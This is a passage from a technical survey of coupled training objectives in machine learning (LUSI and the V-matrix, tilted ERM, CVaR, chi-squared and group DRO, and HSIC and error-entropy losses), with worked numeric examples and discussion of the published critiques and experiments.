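Vapnik and Izmailov (2019), in *Rethinking Statistical Learning Theory*, added a second ingredient called learning using statistical invariants (LUSI). It draws on the difference between two kinds of convergence. A sequence of functions converges strongly to f₀ if its average squared difference from f₀ goes to zero. It converges weakly if, for every fixed square-integrable function φ, the average of φ times the functions in the sequence approaches the average of φ times f₀. Strong convergence implies weak convergence, but the converse is not true in general. For example, as k grows, 1 + cos(kx) converges weakly to 1 because the oscillations average out against any fixed φ, but its root-mean-square difference from 1 stays near 0.7. Within a compact set of functions, which rules out such ever-faster oscillation, weak convergence also implies strong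 convergence.

In practice LUSI uses a few chosen functions φ, called predicates, and requires of each that

Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) f(xᵢ) = Σᵢ φ(xᵢ) yᵢ

This equation is a statistical invariant. The predicate φ(x) = 1 requires the expected number of positives to equal the actual number, and φ(x) = x requires the predicted average position of the positives to equal the actual average. For images, Vapnik suggested using cosine patterns, measures of symmetry, and derivatives that describe how a picture changes under a small rotation or stretch as predicates. A model that satisfies such an invariant may still give a different answer when a picture is rotated, because the invariant constrains only a total over the training set.

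Vapnik (2019), in *Complete Statistical Theory of Learning*, an article with the same title as the lecture, distinguishes two selection problems. The learner first uses the data to select an admissible set of functions, and then selects one function from it. The predicates define the admissible set. An approximate version turns them into a penalty and minimises

r′(τ̂V + τP)r, with τ̂ + τ = 1

where P averages the products φ(xᵢ)φ(xⱼ) over the predicates. For φ = 1, the penalty r′Pr is the square of the total residual. It is 0.36 for the residuals (0.3, 0.3, 0) and zero for (0.3, −0.3, 0).

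The V-matrix also gives a penalty of this kind. For each threshold t, the predicate is 1 for inputs up to t and 0 above it. Squaring the sum of the residuals for inputs up to t, then integrating over t, gives r′Vr. V therefore covers an infinite family of simple predicates, and P adds a few chosen for the task.

The method requires only one change to the training of a neural network. Backpropagation for squared error starts from the vector of residuals on the training examples, and Vapnik first multiplies this vector by τ̂V + τP. With V alone and the three inputs above, residuals of (0.3, 0.3, 0) become (0.39, 0.30, 0.06), so training also shifts the third prediction, although it is already correct. Residuals of (0.3, −0.3, 0) become (0.09, 0, 0), so the second example contributes nothing to the gradient, although its prediction is off by 0.3.

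### Does LUSI need fewer examples?

Vapnik and Izmailov (2020), in *Complete statistical theory of learning*, claim that LUSI matches the performance of standard methods with fewer training examples. Vapnik gave some supporting results in the lecture, comparing a V-matrix with invariants against a support vector machine (SVM), a kernel classifier that fits a boundary with a wide margin. The error rate fell from 25.94% with the SVM to 22.73% with the V-matrix and invariants on diabetes records (562 training examples), from 19.03% to 15.10% on MAGIC telescope readings (1,005), from 25.48% to 23.02% on breast cancer data (134), and from 12.06% to 10.58% on bank marketing data (445).

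Varying the number of examples gives a more direct test. On MAGIC, the new method had an error rate of 17.35% with 242 examples, while the SVM still had 18.03% with 1,903. On the diabetes data, the new method had 24.56% with 151 examples, against 25.43% for the SVM with 612. If these figures are representative, the new method needs far fewer examples than the SVM. But the two methods differ in the loss, the V-matrix and the invariants, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the coupling contributed. The SVM results are also somewhat erratic, since its error on MAGIC rose from 20.51% to 20.93% when the training set grew from 242 to 491 examples.

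Vapnik also found an extra invariant for the diabetes data by looking for a region where the current model disagreed with the evidence. He used a box in the plane of body mass index and glucose, with a predicate equal to 1 inside it and 0 outside. Adding this invariant lowered the error from 22.73% to 22.07%. He compared this to physicists revising a theory after an observation contradicts it. In his view, how to choose the predicates is the only question that the statistical theory leaves open, and answering it is the part of learning that requires intelligence. The claim about data therefore depends on someone knowing which predicates to use. He argued that some very informative predicates must exist because any square-integrable function can be one, but this gives no method for finding them.

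The neural-network experiments used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, 100 for each class, in batches of six. The predicate φ = 1 reduced the error rate from 3.1% to 2.9%, a single cosine predicate reduced it from 3.4% to 3.3%, and sixteen cosine predicates reduced it from 3.4% to 2.8%. The baseline differed by 0.3 points between these runs, which is more than the first two improvements, so only the last looks like a possible effect. All three experiments set V = I, so they tested the predicates but not the V-matrix. The small batches may also have weakened the coupling. If the penalty uses only pairs within a batch, each example interacts with five others per step instead of 999. Networks have changed a great deal since then, but later tests by LUSI's critics also used small ones.

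### The critique of 2025

Vapnik claimed that each additional predicate reduces the capacity of the admissible set of functions, whereas each additional feature increases it. Liu, Fokoué and Krutz (2025), in *Learning Using Statistical Invariants*, argue that predicates do not work as Vapnik and Izmailov intended, because a predicate restricts only the model's outputs on the training inputs. A model that reproduces every training label has no residuals, so it satisfies every possible invariant. If two networks both fit a set of medical scans perfectly, one by recognising tumours and the other by recognising a hospital's stamp in the corner, no predicate can rule out the network that relies on the stamp.

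This is a serious objection for large networks, which can usually fit all their training data. It applies to V too, because r′Vr is also zero when every residual is zero. The objection is weaker for a kernel method with a substantial penalty on roughness, because such a model leaves some residuals nonzero and the predicates affect which ones.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the predicate loss is a weighted sum of squares in rotated coordinates. For three examples and the predicate φ = 1, one of these coordinates is the total residual divided by √3. Adding the predicate term to the ordinary squared error multiplies the weight of that coordinate by four and leaves the other two weights unchanged. Liu and colleagues conclude that the loss cannot give the model structural information such as a symmetry. But the same algebra holds for any loss of the form r′Mr with a symmetric matrix M, including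 r′Vr. The rotation also mixes the residuals of different examples, so the loss remains coupled in the sense used here. Although the theorem shows how limited the effect of the predicate term is, it does not show that the term is useless.

Their third argument concerns the kernel solution. With V = I, training with m predicates is equivalent to kernel ridge regression with a kernel matrix altered by a term of rank m. For 1,000 examples and the single predicate φ = 1 added at full strength, every entry of K falls by γ/1001. This change is tiny, and Liu and colleagues expect a single predicate to have little effect on data sets of reasonable size. But it makes the penalty term γ about a thousand times smaller for the part of the solution that shifts all predictions together, while leaving it unchanged in the other 999 directions. Whether this helps depends on how much of the model's error lies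 in that one direction.

They add that LUSI trains as if with the altered kernel but predicts with the original one, and they describe this mismatch as a source of bias. Their experiments give this claim little support, since a version that also used the altered kernel for prediction did slightly worse.

The first of those experiments trained a simple network on 5,000 gamma-ray and 1,000 hadron readings from MAGIC, tested it on 3,000 of each, and was repeated five times. A predicate that penalised mistaking hadrons for gamma rays more heavily gave the highest accuracy in most settings, though reweighting the squared errors reached similar accuracy as the penalty grew. Eleven standard predicates (a constant and the ten features) generally gave the lowest accuracy of the four methods, below training with no predicates. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that added knowledge can do harm.

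The experiment's design partly explains this result. The constant predicate pushes the average predicted probability of a gamma ray towards the 83% share of gamma rays in the training data, but their share in the test data was 50%. An invariant estimated from the training data can be wrong after a distribution shift, and enforcing it more strictly then does not help. The successful predicate depended on the labels, whereas Vapnik defines predicates as functions of the input alone.

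The second experiment used the digits 8 and 9, which differ mostly in their lower halves. Following a suggestion by Vapnik and Izmailov, Liu and colleagues built a predicate from the pixels in that half to make the network concentrate on it. When they traced each prediction back to the pixels behind it, they found no clear pattern. But randomly deleting pixels from the upper half during training, with probability 0.6, shifted the network's reliance to the lower half. The deletion had minimal effect on accuracy, so the experiment is evidence about which pixels the network used, not about how well it classified.

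In the third experiment, they used 1,200 examples, gave a kernel model two of the ten MAGIC features, and tried to supply the information in the other eight through predicates. LUSI did no better than the baseline. Adding a kernel built from those eight features improved accuracy significantly, and the same happened on data sets of banknotes and breast tumours. This is probably their most convincing experiment, because the extra features contained useful information that the predicates didn't supply.

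Liu and colleagues concede that LUSI can bring marginal improvements under specific conditions, and they call it a timely and important step towards using expert knowledge in learning. They also accept that the V-matrix is more flexible than the predicates, because it can have any structure and full rank. But they think this further weakens the case for predicates, because a practitioner could design the matrix or the kernel directly. Zhu and colleagues (2024) had already moved in that direction by building a V-matrix from clusters in the input data. Their work predates the critique, so it does not answer the objection that a model which fits every label satisfies every invariant.

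## What is gained by weighting the worst-fitted examples more?

The V-matrix loss depends on where the inputs lie and on the signs of the errors. A simpler group of coupled objectives uses only the list of losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ and usually gives the large ones more influence than an average would. One reason is that an average can hide failures on a small part of the data. A classifier with 4% error overall may get 40% of a rare class wrong if that class makes up a tenth of the examples. Another reason is that the average of widely varying losses estimates the true risk less reliably than the average of similar ones.

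### Seven ways to weight three losses

The gradient of each of these objectives is a weighted sum of the per-example gradients, so we can compare the objectives by their weights. Suppose a model has losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2.0 on three examples, with a mean of 0.77 and a variance of 0.76.

| Objective | Value | Weight on 0.1 | Weight on 0.2 | Weight on 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
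| Mean + 0.25 × variance | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Tilted ERM, t = 1 | 1.18 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Tilted ERM, t = −1 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| Chi-squared DRO, ρ = 1.5 | 1.64 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| CVaR, worst third | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Group DRO | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Adding λ times the variance of the losses to their mean gives example i a gradient weight of (1/n)[1 + 2λ(ℓᵢ − mean)], which grows linearly with its loss.

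Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, proposed the objective

J = (1/t) ln( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(tℓᵢ) )

Here the weights are proportional to exp(tℓᵢ). J approaches the average loss as t approaches zero, the largest loss as t goes to infinity, and the smallest loss as t goes to negative infinity. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that statisticians and information theorists had studied variants of tilting extensively, but machine learning researchers had rarely used them.

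CVaR, the average loss over the worst-fitted fraction q of the training examples, is an upper bound on the average loss of any subgroup containing at least that fraction of them. This is useful when nobody has labelled the subgroups that matter, because the bound holds however they are defined. If the worst tenth of the losses average 0.8, then every subgroup that makes up a tenth or more of the data averages at most 0.8. However, the worst tenth may be a miscellaneous collection that corresponds to no group anyone cares about.

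Chi-squared DRO chooses the weights pᵢ that make Σ pᵢℓᵢ as large as possible, subject to a limit on how far they move from 1/n:

½ Σᵢ (npᵢ − 1)² ≤ ρ, with pᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ pᵢ = 1

Group DRO minimises the largest average loss among labelled groups. In the table, one group contains the losses 0.1 and 2.0 and the other contains only 0.2. The example with a loss of 0.1 gets half of the total weight because it belongs to the group with the higher average loss, although the model fits it best.

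### When a variance penalty rewards errors

The variance penalty is flawed when λ is large because it can give well-fitted examples negative weights, so that training pushes their losses up. In the example, this happens once λ exceeds 0.75. At λ = 1, the weights are −0.11, −0.04 and 1.16, and raising the loss on the best-fitted example from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the objective from 1.529 to 1.520.

Penalising the standard deviation of the losses instead of the variance can also give examples negative weights. If the objective is the mean loss plus c standard deviations, the weight on example i is (1/n)[1 + c(ℓᵢ − mean)/s], where s is the standard deviation. This is negative when ℓᵢ is more than s/c below the mean.

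Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, showed that chi-squared DRO gives the same weights, with c = √(2ρ/n), as long as no weight is negative. In the example this holds up to c = 1.31. Beyond that, DRO sets the lowest weight to zero instead of letting it go negative. At c = 2, the mean plus two standard deviations is 2.51, more than any of the three losses, whereas chi-squared DRO puts all the weight on the largest loss and returns 2.0.

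DRO also keeps the training problem convex if each loss is a convex function of the weights, whereas adding a standard deviation generally does not. Convexity matters for linear models because it lets gradient descent find the global minimum. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so for networks the main benefit of DRO is that a larger error on an example never lowers the training objective.

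### How much of the coupling is real?

Tilted ERM is ERM with a reshaped loss, as the earlier example with t = 1 showed and as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The loss becomes exp(tℓ) for positive t and 1 − exp(tℓ) for negative t, so strictly speaking, tilted ERM is not a coupled objective.

The other objectives couple the training examples, but often only through one number, which for CVaR is the threshold τ. If τ* is the threshold at the end of a successful minimisation, the same model also minimises the average of max(ℓ − τ*, 0), which is ERM with a per-example loss that is zero whenever ℓ is below τ*. The variance of the losses is the smallest possible average of (ℓ − m)² over all numbers m, so with m fixed, the variance penalty gives the per-example loss ℓ + λ(ℓ − m)². This loss decreases in ℓ when ℓ is below m − 1/(2λ), so those examples get negative weights. Chi-squared DRO similarly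 reduces to minimising the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)² for a suitable η. In the example, η is about −0.11, so the weights are proportional to 0.21, 0.31 and 2.11.

Group DRO has one weight per group. If the losses are convex, its solution also minimises some fixed weighted average of the group losses, although nobody knows the right weights in advance. This result does not cover deep networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters. Once a network can fit every training example, the benefit of group DRO depends heavily on regularisation.

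So ERM with a suitable loss could reach any model that these objectives reach, except perhaps for group DRO. These objectives choose the threshold automatically and move it as training proceeds. This is convenient because a fixed threshold of 1.0 that isolates the worst tenth of examples early in training may lie above every loss later on.

The coupling complicates training in batches, because computing one of these objectives separately on each batch gives a biased result. With a batch of one example, for instance, CVaR, tilted ERM and chi-squared DRO all equal the ordinary loss on that example. Larger batches reduce this bias, and for some objectives they also make the gradient less noisy. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the variance of the batch gradient falls in proportion to one over the batch size for CVaR and for a version of chi-squared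 DRO that penalises distance from equal weights. For the version with a fixed limit ρ, there are cases at every batch size in which the variance stays above a floor set by ρ.

### The guarantee for chi-squared DRO

The statistical argument starts from refined ERM bounds. With high probability, and for all candidate models at once, the true risk is at most the average training loss plus C₁√(variance/n) + C₂/n. If two models have the same average training loss, the one whose losses vary less has the tighter bound. Duchi and Namkoong credit Maurer and Pontil with the idea of minimising such a bound directly, and use chi-squared DRO to do so tractably.

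Their main result is an expansion of the DRO objective for losses within a range of width M:

J = mean + √(2ρs²/n) − error, with the error between 0 and 2Mρ/n

The error is zero if the variance s² is at least 2ρM²/n. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, M is 1, s is 0.4 and ρ is 5. The variance is 0.16, well above the required 0.001, so the error is zero and the robust objective equals the mean plus 0.0126.

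This robustness is very mild. An example whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets only about 3% more weight than under ERM. Protection against distribution shift needs much larger changes in weight, such as the fivefold weights for the night-time photographs in the earlier example, which require a ρ of about 8,900 instead of 5. With a small ρ, DRO corrects for chance variation in the training sample, and this correction shrinks as n grows. Even with a large ρ, DRO only reweights examples in the training set, so it cannot represent a hospital or camera that contributed no data.

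With this small correction, the true risk of the chosen model is, with high probability, close to the lowest attainable value of the risk plus a multiple of √(variance/n). This can be lower than the risk ERM achieves if some model has both low risk and low variance. Duchi and Namkoong construct such a case, in which the task is to estimate the median of a variable that is 0 with probability 1/√n and otherwise −1 or 1 with equal probability. The loss is |θ − x| − |x|, which is zero for every x at the correct answer, θ = 0. For n of 20 or more, ERM chooses −1 or 1 with a probability of at least 8.8%, and its excess risk is then 1/√n. The excess risk of the robust estimate is at most 45 ln(n)/n, with probability at least 1 − 4/n.

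They describe the example as specially constructed, and the constants in the bound are large. At 10,000 examples, the bound for the robust estimate is 0.041, while the loss from an unlucky ERM run is 0.01. The bound falls below that run's loss only above roughly 330,000 examples, though the robust estimate itself may well be better with fewer.

The guarantee also weakens as the model grows, because ρ must increase with the number of parameters. In one version of the result, ρ is at least the number of parameters times ln(2nDL), where D is the diameter of the parameter set and L measures how fast the loss can change. For a million weights and 10,000 examples, with DL set to 1, ρ is about 9.9 million. DRO can then put all the weight on about five examples, and the additive error in the bound is thousands of times the largest possible loss. The bound is therefore too loose to be useful for large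 networks, as are simple counting arguments for ERM.

Duchi and Namkoong also show that DRO cannot always beat ERM. When the model is correctly specified and the sample is large, ERM is often already efficient, and the variance term can add a bias of order √(ρ/n) to the estimated parameters. This bias vanishes for linear regression with Gaussian noise.

### Bounds that avoid counting models

*Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zeng and Lam, 2021) gives another way to handle large sets of candidate models. Suppose the true distribution lies within the set over which DRO takes the worst case. The robust model's true risk is then at most its worst-case risk, which is at most that of the best candidate, because DRO chose the model with the lowest worst-case risk. If the best candidate has a true risk of 0.10 and a worst-case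 risk of 0.13, the robust model has a true risk of at most 0.13, however many other candidates there are. ERM has no comparable argument, because the training loss of the model it selects can be lower than that model's true risk.

The difficulty is making the set large enough to contain the true distribution. A chi-squared ball around the training data contains only distributions over the training examples, so it never contains a continuous distribution. Zeng and Lam's explicit chi-squared bound therefore covers only variables with a finite number m of possible values. It also requires at least 10⁶m²/(p³δ²) training examples, where p is the probability of the rarest value and δ is the tolerated failure probability. With ten equally likely values and δ = 0.05, that is 40 trillion examples.

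Other distances between distributions avoid this restriction. With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another, the bound for n examples shrinks only as n^(−1/d) when the data have d > 2 dimensions. At 10,000 examples and 100 dimensions, that factor is 0.91. The maximum mean discrepancy, a distance defined by a kernel, gives a much better bound. With a Gaussian kernel, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the excess risk is at most about 0.07M, where M measures how rough the best candidate's loss is as a function of the example. M can be infinite, and Zeng and Lam prove a bound for one such case that shrinks extremely slowly with n. They also point out that the ERM bound is better when the set of candidates is small compared with the set of functions the kernel allows.

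Their experiment shows how large the advantage can be in ideal conditions. They adapted a simulation by Duchi and Namkoong with the loss ½‖θ − v‖² + z·(θ − v), where z is pure noise. At the correct answer, θ = v, the noise term is zero, so the loss has no variance there. With 200 examples and the largest noise, DRO's excess risk was below 10⁻²⁰ and ERM's was about 10. But the learner knew v in advance, and few real problems have a solution at which every possible example has zero loss.

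The bound by Futami and Fujisawa multiplies a measure of memorisation by a sensitivity L that depends on the objective. For the average of losses between 0 and 1, their method gives an L of at most 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. For CVaR on the worst fraction q, L is at most the smaller of 1/(q√n) and 2/√(qn). With 10,000 examples, these limits are 0.01 for the average, 0.063 for the worst tenth and 0.2 for the worst hundredth. For the same amount of memorisation, the guarantee for the worst tenth therefore needs about 40 times as much data to be as tight as the guarantee for the average. This makes sense because CVaR uses only a fraction of the examples.

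For chi-squared DRO, L falls as 1/√n, so four times as much data halves it. L falls more slowly with some related divergences, which let DRO concentrate the weights more, and with one of them halving L takes eight times as much data. The bounds also don't cover whether training finds a good minimum.

Futami and Fujisawa estimated the CVaR bound for a vision transformer trained on photographs of celebrities. They averaged the worst 80% of the losses, which is close to an ordinary average. The estimate was far larger than the observed gap at every sample size. They call the result a proxy rather than a bound because the estimate of memorisation can be biased. No guarantee of this kind yet explains the performance of a large network trained on its worst-fitted examples.

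### Experiments on rare classes

Duchi and Namkoong tested chi-squared DRO with linear models on two real classification problems. The first was to predict whether the HIV-1 protease enzyme cuts a given protein fragment. The data set had 6,590 fragments, of which 1,360 were positive. They averaged the results over 50 random training-test splits.

| Test result | ERM | ρ = 100 | ρ = 1,000 | ρ = 10,000 |
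|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, all examples | 6.39% | 5.92% | 5.92% | 5.67% |
| Error, rare class | 18.79% | 17.04% | 16.33% | 14.65% |
| Error, common class | 3.17% | 3.02% | 3.20% | 3.32% |
| Average logistic loss | 0.171 | 0.176 | 0.194 | 0.303 |

DRO reduced the error on the rare class by about four percentage points, with almost no increase in error on the common class. This improvement seems to come from fitting the training labels better, whereas the theoretical argument for penalising variance is that it makes training performance more reliable. With ρ = 10,000, the error on the training set fell from 5.52% to 2.39%, and the generalisation gap grew from 0.9 to 3.3 points. This value of ρ is also far outside the range where the theory is useful, as it allows DRO to put all the weight on any 23% of the training examples.

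The logistic loss rose while the classification error fell, which Duchi and Namkoong said they could not explain. Part of this result is unsurprising, since ERM minimises the average logistic loss directly and any other objective will do worse on it in training. The higher loss means that someone who needs accurate probabilities rather than correct decisions could be worse off with DRO.

The second problem was to assign topics to about 800,000 Reuters news articles. Economics was the rarest category, with 15% of the articles. ERM found 67.6% of the economics articles, and 89.0% of the economics labels it assigned were correct. DRO with ρ = 100,000 found 76.8%, with 86.6% of its economics labels correct. With ρ = 1,000,000, it found 79.7%, but only 74.8% of these labels were correct. Too large a ρ therefore adds many incorrect labels while finding few additional articles.

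Both tests used linear models with no change in distribution between training and use. In 2020, Li and colleagues applied tilting to neural networks trained to distinguish the digits 4 and 9, with one digit making up 98% to 99.5% of the training data. Tilted ERM with t = 50 matched or exceeded methods designed for unbalanced classes. This is a very strong tilt, since an example whose loss is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 148 times its weight. It worked on clean handwritten digits, where a high loss usually means that the example is rare or difficult. None of these results covers large modern networks, where ordinary training may already fit the rare class.

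### When the worst-fitted examples are wrong

A large loss can also mean that the label is wrong. If the example with a loss of 2.0 in the first table is mislabelled, ERM gives it a third of the total weight, tilting with t = 1 gives it three quarters, and CVaR gives it all of the weight. If 5% of a data set's labels are wrong and the model fits the rest well, the 5% of examples with the largest losses will be almost entirely mislabelled examples.

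The objection also applies when people honestly disagree and no label is a mistake. In preference training, a language model learns from people's choices between two answers. Suppose that 90% of people prefer answer A, and let p be the probability the model gives A. ERM with cross-entropy reaches its minimum at p = 0.9. Tilting with t = 1 instead minimises 0.9/p + 0.1/(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.75. The tilted model still prefers A, but it understates how many people do, and more data would not correct this.

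One remedy is to make the tilt negative. With t = −1, the loss of 2.0 gets a weight of only 0.07. Li and colleagues tested this by randomising some of the labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and training an Inception network on the result. The table gives the accuracy on clean test images.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 80% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5% | 71.9% | 28.4% |
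| Generalised cross-entropy | 80.5% | 75.0% | 43.3% |
| MentorNet with 5,000 clean images | 80.0% | 76.3% | 46.1% |
| Tilted ERM, negative t | 79.5% | 76.8% | 45.5% |

The improvement over ERM is large when most labels are wrong, but it is not evidence that coupling the examples helps. With cross-entropy, exp(−qℓ) is the probability of the given label raised to the power q. Generalised cross-entropy is the per-example loss (1 − p^q)/q, which has the same minimisers as tilted ERM with t = −q, whatever the network or data set. The differences between those two rows must therefore come from the choice of t and the details of training. The ranking may no longer hold, because networks and data sets have grown a great deal since.

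More recent theory also supports negative tilting. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, prove generalisation bounds for losses with no upper limit, which the basic ERM bound excludes. The bounds require only that the loss has a bounded moment of order 1 + ε, for some ε between 0 and 1, and they shrink as n^(−ε/(1+ε)). The paper also proves guarantees for training data that contain noisy outliers.

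Negative tilting has the opposite weakness, because it gives little weight to rare examples that the model has not yet learned. The loss alone does not show whether an example is rare or mislabelled, so choosing the sign of the tilt requires outside knowledge, some of which group labels can supply. Li and colleagues combine a negative tilt within each group with a positive tilt between groups. Suppose that a common class has three examples with losses of 0.2, and a rare class has three with losses of 1, 1 and 5, the last of which is mislabelled. A single tilt of 1 gives the mislabelled example 94% of the weight. With a tilt of −1 within each class and 1 between the classes, the mislabelled example gets 0.7% and the two correctly labelled rare examples get 38% each.

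Another option is to discard the largest losses and average the next largest, one of the rank-based losses that Hu and colleagues describe. An engineer who expects 5% of the labels to be wrong could drop the worst-fitted 5% of examples and train on the next 10%. This works only if the estimate is about right. If only 1% are wrong, the method also discards 4% of the data that is correctly labelled and that the model most needs to learn.

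Group averages reduce the influence of single mistakes, but an entire group can have a high loss for reasons that training cannot change. Suppose group DRO is used to set the mixture of a language model's training data, with code and forum posts as the groups. The lowest achievable loss per word is 2.5 on forum posts and 0.8 on code, and the model is currently at 2.6 and 1.5. Group DRO would put all the weight on forum posts, where almost nothing is left to learn. Subtracting each group's achievable loss, approximated in practice by the loss of a well-trained reference model, leaves 0.1 for forum posts and 0.7 for code, so the weight moves to code.

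## Should a model's errors be independent of its inputs?

An objective computed only from the list of losses does not depend on which inputs produced them. A model that is wrong mainly on night-time photographs can have the same losses as one that is wrong equally often by day and by night, but only the first gets worse when the share of night-time photographs rises. In *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion*, Greenfeld and Shalit (2020) proposed training a model so that its residuals are statistically independent of its inputs. The method is meant for covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not, and it uses no data from the new distribution.

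The loss, which penalises dependence between a model's residuals and its inputs, comes from *Regression by dependence minimization and its application to causal inference* by Mooij, Janzing and colleagues (2009), who wanted to tell causes from effects. Suppose each label is f₀(x) plus noise that is independent of x. The residuals are then independent of x only if the model equals f₀ plus a constant, because any other difference from f₀ shifts the residuals by different amounts at different inputs.

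### Measuring dependence with two kernels

Two variables are independent if no function of one is correlated with any function of the other. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) turns this into a single number. One kernel, k, defines a space of functions of the input, and another, l, defines a space of functions of the residual. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances between the members of an orthonormal basis of the first space and those of the second. With Gaussian kernels it is zero only when the variables are independent. The estimate from n examples is

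HSIC = (1/n²) tr(KHLH) = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ

where Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ), Lᵢⱼ = l(rᵢ, rⱼ), and H is the identity matrix minus 1/n in every entry. Multiplying K by H on both sides gives K̃, whose rows and columns each add up to zero. Every pair of examples therefore enters the loss, and a pair raises it when both the inputs and the residuals are more alike than usual.

For four examples with inputs 0, 0, 1 and 1, and Gaussian kernels of width 1, HSIC is 0.155 if the residuals are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and zero if they are 1, −1, 1 and −1, although the squared errors are the same. HSIC also couples the examples. If the first two residuals are both 1, HSIC is lowest when the last two are also 1, and if the first two are both −1, it is lowest when the last two are also −1. With a sum of per-example losses, or any increasing function of that sum, the best values for the last two residuals could not depend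 on the first two.

### What a richer kernel demands

With linear kernels, k(x, x′) = xx′ and l(r, r′) = rr′, the trace formula reduces to

HSIC = [ (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(rᵢ − r̄) ]²

which is the squared covariance of input and residual. For a linear model f(x) = wx + b, this covariance is w·Var(x) − Cov(x, y). It vanishes at w = Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the least-squares slope, so in this case the criterion adds nothing to ERM with squared error.

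A Gaussian kernel on the inputs detects curved patterns in the residuals that linear correlation misses. For example, a least-squares line fitted to the points (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) is flat at height ⅔. The residuals are −⅓, ⅔ and −⅓, which have no linear correlation with the input but clearly depend on it. If the residuals have a Gaussian kernel too, their spread and skew must also be the same at every input.

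Mooij and colleagues argued that this means the method needs no assumptions about the shape of the noise. They drew 300 points from y = x² plus noise and compared HSIC regression with least squares and a Gaussian process, another standard regression method. With Gaussian noise, the residuals of all three passed a test of independence. With skewed noise, only the residuals of HSIC regression passed, with a p-value of 0.55 against 0.0010 and 0.0028 for the other two. But the test used the same quantity that HSIC regression minimises, and it was hard to tell by eye which curve fitted best. They also note that least squares converges to the true function as the data grow, so any advantage of HSIC regression in this setting is limited to finite samples.

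The intercept must be set separately because a Gaussian kernel depends only on differences between residuals. A model that is 1 too high everywhere has an HSIC of zero. After training, one therefore subtracts the mean residual from every prediction. If the residuals are independent of the inputs, this correction remains right when the input distribution shifts.

### The bound on loss after a shift

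Let w(x) be the density of an input x in use divided by its density in training, and let g(r) be the loss as a function of the residual r. The expected loss in use is the average of w(x)g(r) over the training distribution. Since w averages 1 over that distribution, the change in expected loss from training to use equals the covariance of w(x) and g(r).

In the earlier example, where the share of night-time photographs rises from 10% to 50%, w is 5 for night photographs and 0.56 for day photographs. If the average loss is 0.2 by night and 0.1 by day, the covariance between w and the loss is 0.04, so the expected loss rises from 0.11 to 0.15. If the residuals have the same distribution by night and by day, the expected loss stays the same for any new mixture of the two.

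Greenfeld and Shalit use HSIC to bound the worst case over a whole class of shifts. If w has norm at most A in the space defined by k, and g has norm at most B in the space defined by l, then

expected loss in use ≤ expected loss in training + A · B · √HSIC

The norms measure roughness, and the square root appears because HSIC is a squared norm. The HSIC here is the true value, which we can only estimate from a training sample.

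The probability of each label given the input must stay the same, and the new data cannot include kinds of input that never occur in training. This second restriction also applies to DRO. The ratio w must also be smooth, or A becomes large. With a Gaussian kernel every function in the space is bounded, so the theorem does not directly cover the squared error. The bound also contains the training loss, which can be large even when HSIC is low, so it seems better to add HSIC to an ordinary loss as a penalty than to replace the loss with it.

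### An earlier loss on pairs of residuals

Engineers in signal processing already had a pairwise objective on residuals. Erdogmus and Principe (2002), in *An error-entropy minimization algorithm for supervised training of nonlinear adaptive systems*, trained models to minimise the entropy of the residuals, a measure of how spread out their distribution is. For the usual version, Rényi's quadratic entropy, this means maximising

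(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ κ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

where κ is a Gaussian kernel. Principe, Xu and colleagues, in *Learning from Examples with Information Theoretic Criteria*, compared such sums to a potential created by interactions among data samples. Residuals that are close together attract each other strongly, while distant ones hardly interact.

This helps when the noise has outliers. Suppose the inputs are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the labels are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14. Least squares gives a slope of 3 and residuals of −2, 0, 2, 4 and −4, whose average similarity under a kernel of width 1 is 0.21. A slope of 1 makes four of the residuals equal and raises the average to 0.68, so it scores better under minimum error entropy. The objective again leaves the intercept undetermined. Setting the mean residual to zero would move the line up by 2, away from the first four points, whereas setting the median residual to zero would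 keep the line on them.

When the kernel is very wide, κ falls almost in proportion to the squared difference between residuals. The average of that squared difference is twice the residuals' variance, so the method approaches least squares. *Learning Theory Approach to Minimum Error Entropy Criterion* (Hu, Fan and colleagues, 2012) proved that the method converges in this regime.

The formula does not contain the inputs, but it is closely related to independence. The mutual information between input and residual, another measure of dependence, is the entropy of the residuals minus their entropy given the input. At a fixed input, changing the prediction only shifts the residuals, so their entropy given the input does not depend on the model. Minimising the entropy of the residuals therefore also minimises the mutual information. *Revisiting the Robustness of the Minimum Error Entropy Criterion*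 (Silvestrin, Yu and Hoogendoorn, 2023) concludes that the method should withstand covariate shift. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the lowest attainable dependence may not be zero. In addition, the identity holds for Shannon entropy, while the pairwise formula estimates Rényi entropy.

Erdogmus and Principe compared the criterion with squared error for predicting a chaotic time series and identifying nonlinear systems. *Entropy Minimization for Supervised Digital Communications Channel Equalization* (Santamaría, Erdogmus and Principe, 2002) applied it to correcting distorted signals. Silvestrin and colleagues used it to adapt pretrained networks to new data on five real time series, and reported results competitive with more complicated methods. Their networks trained on some labelled examples from the new distribution, which makes the task easier than the one Greenfeld and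 Shalit set.

### Rotated images and bike rentals

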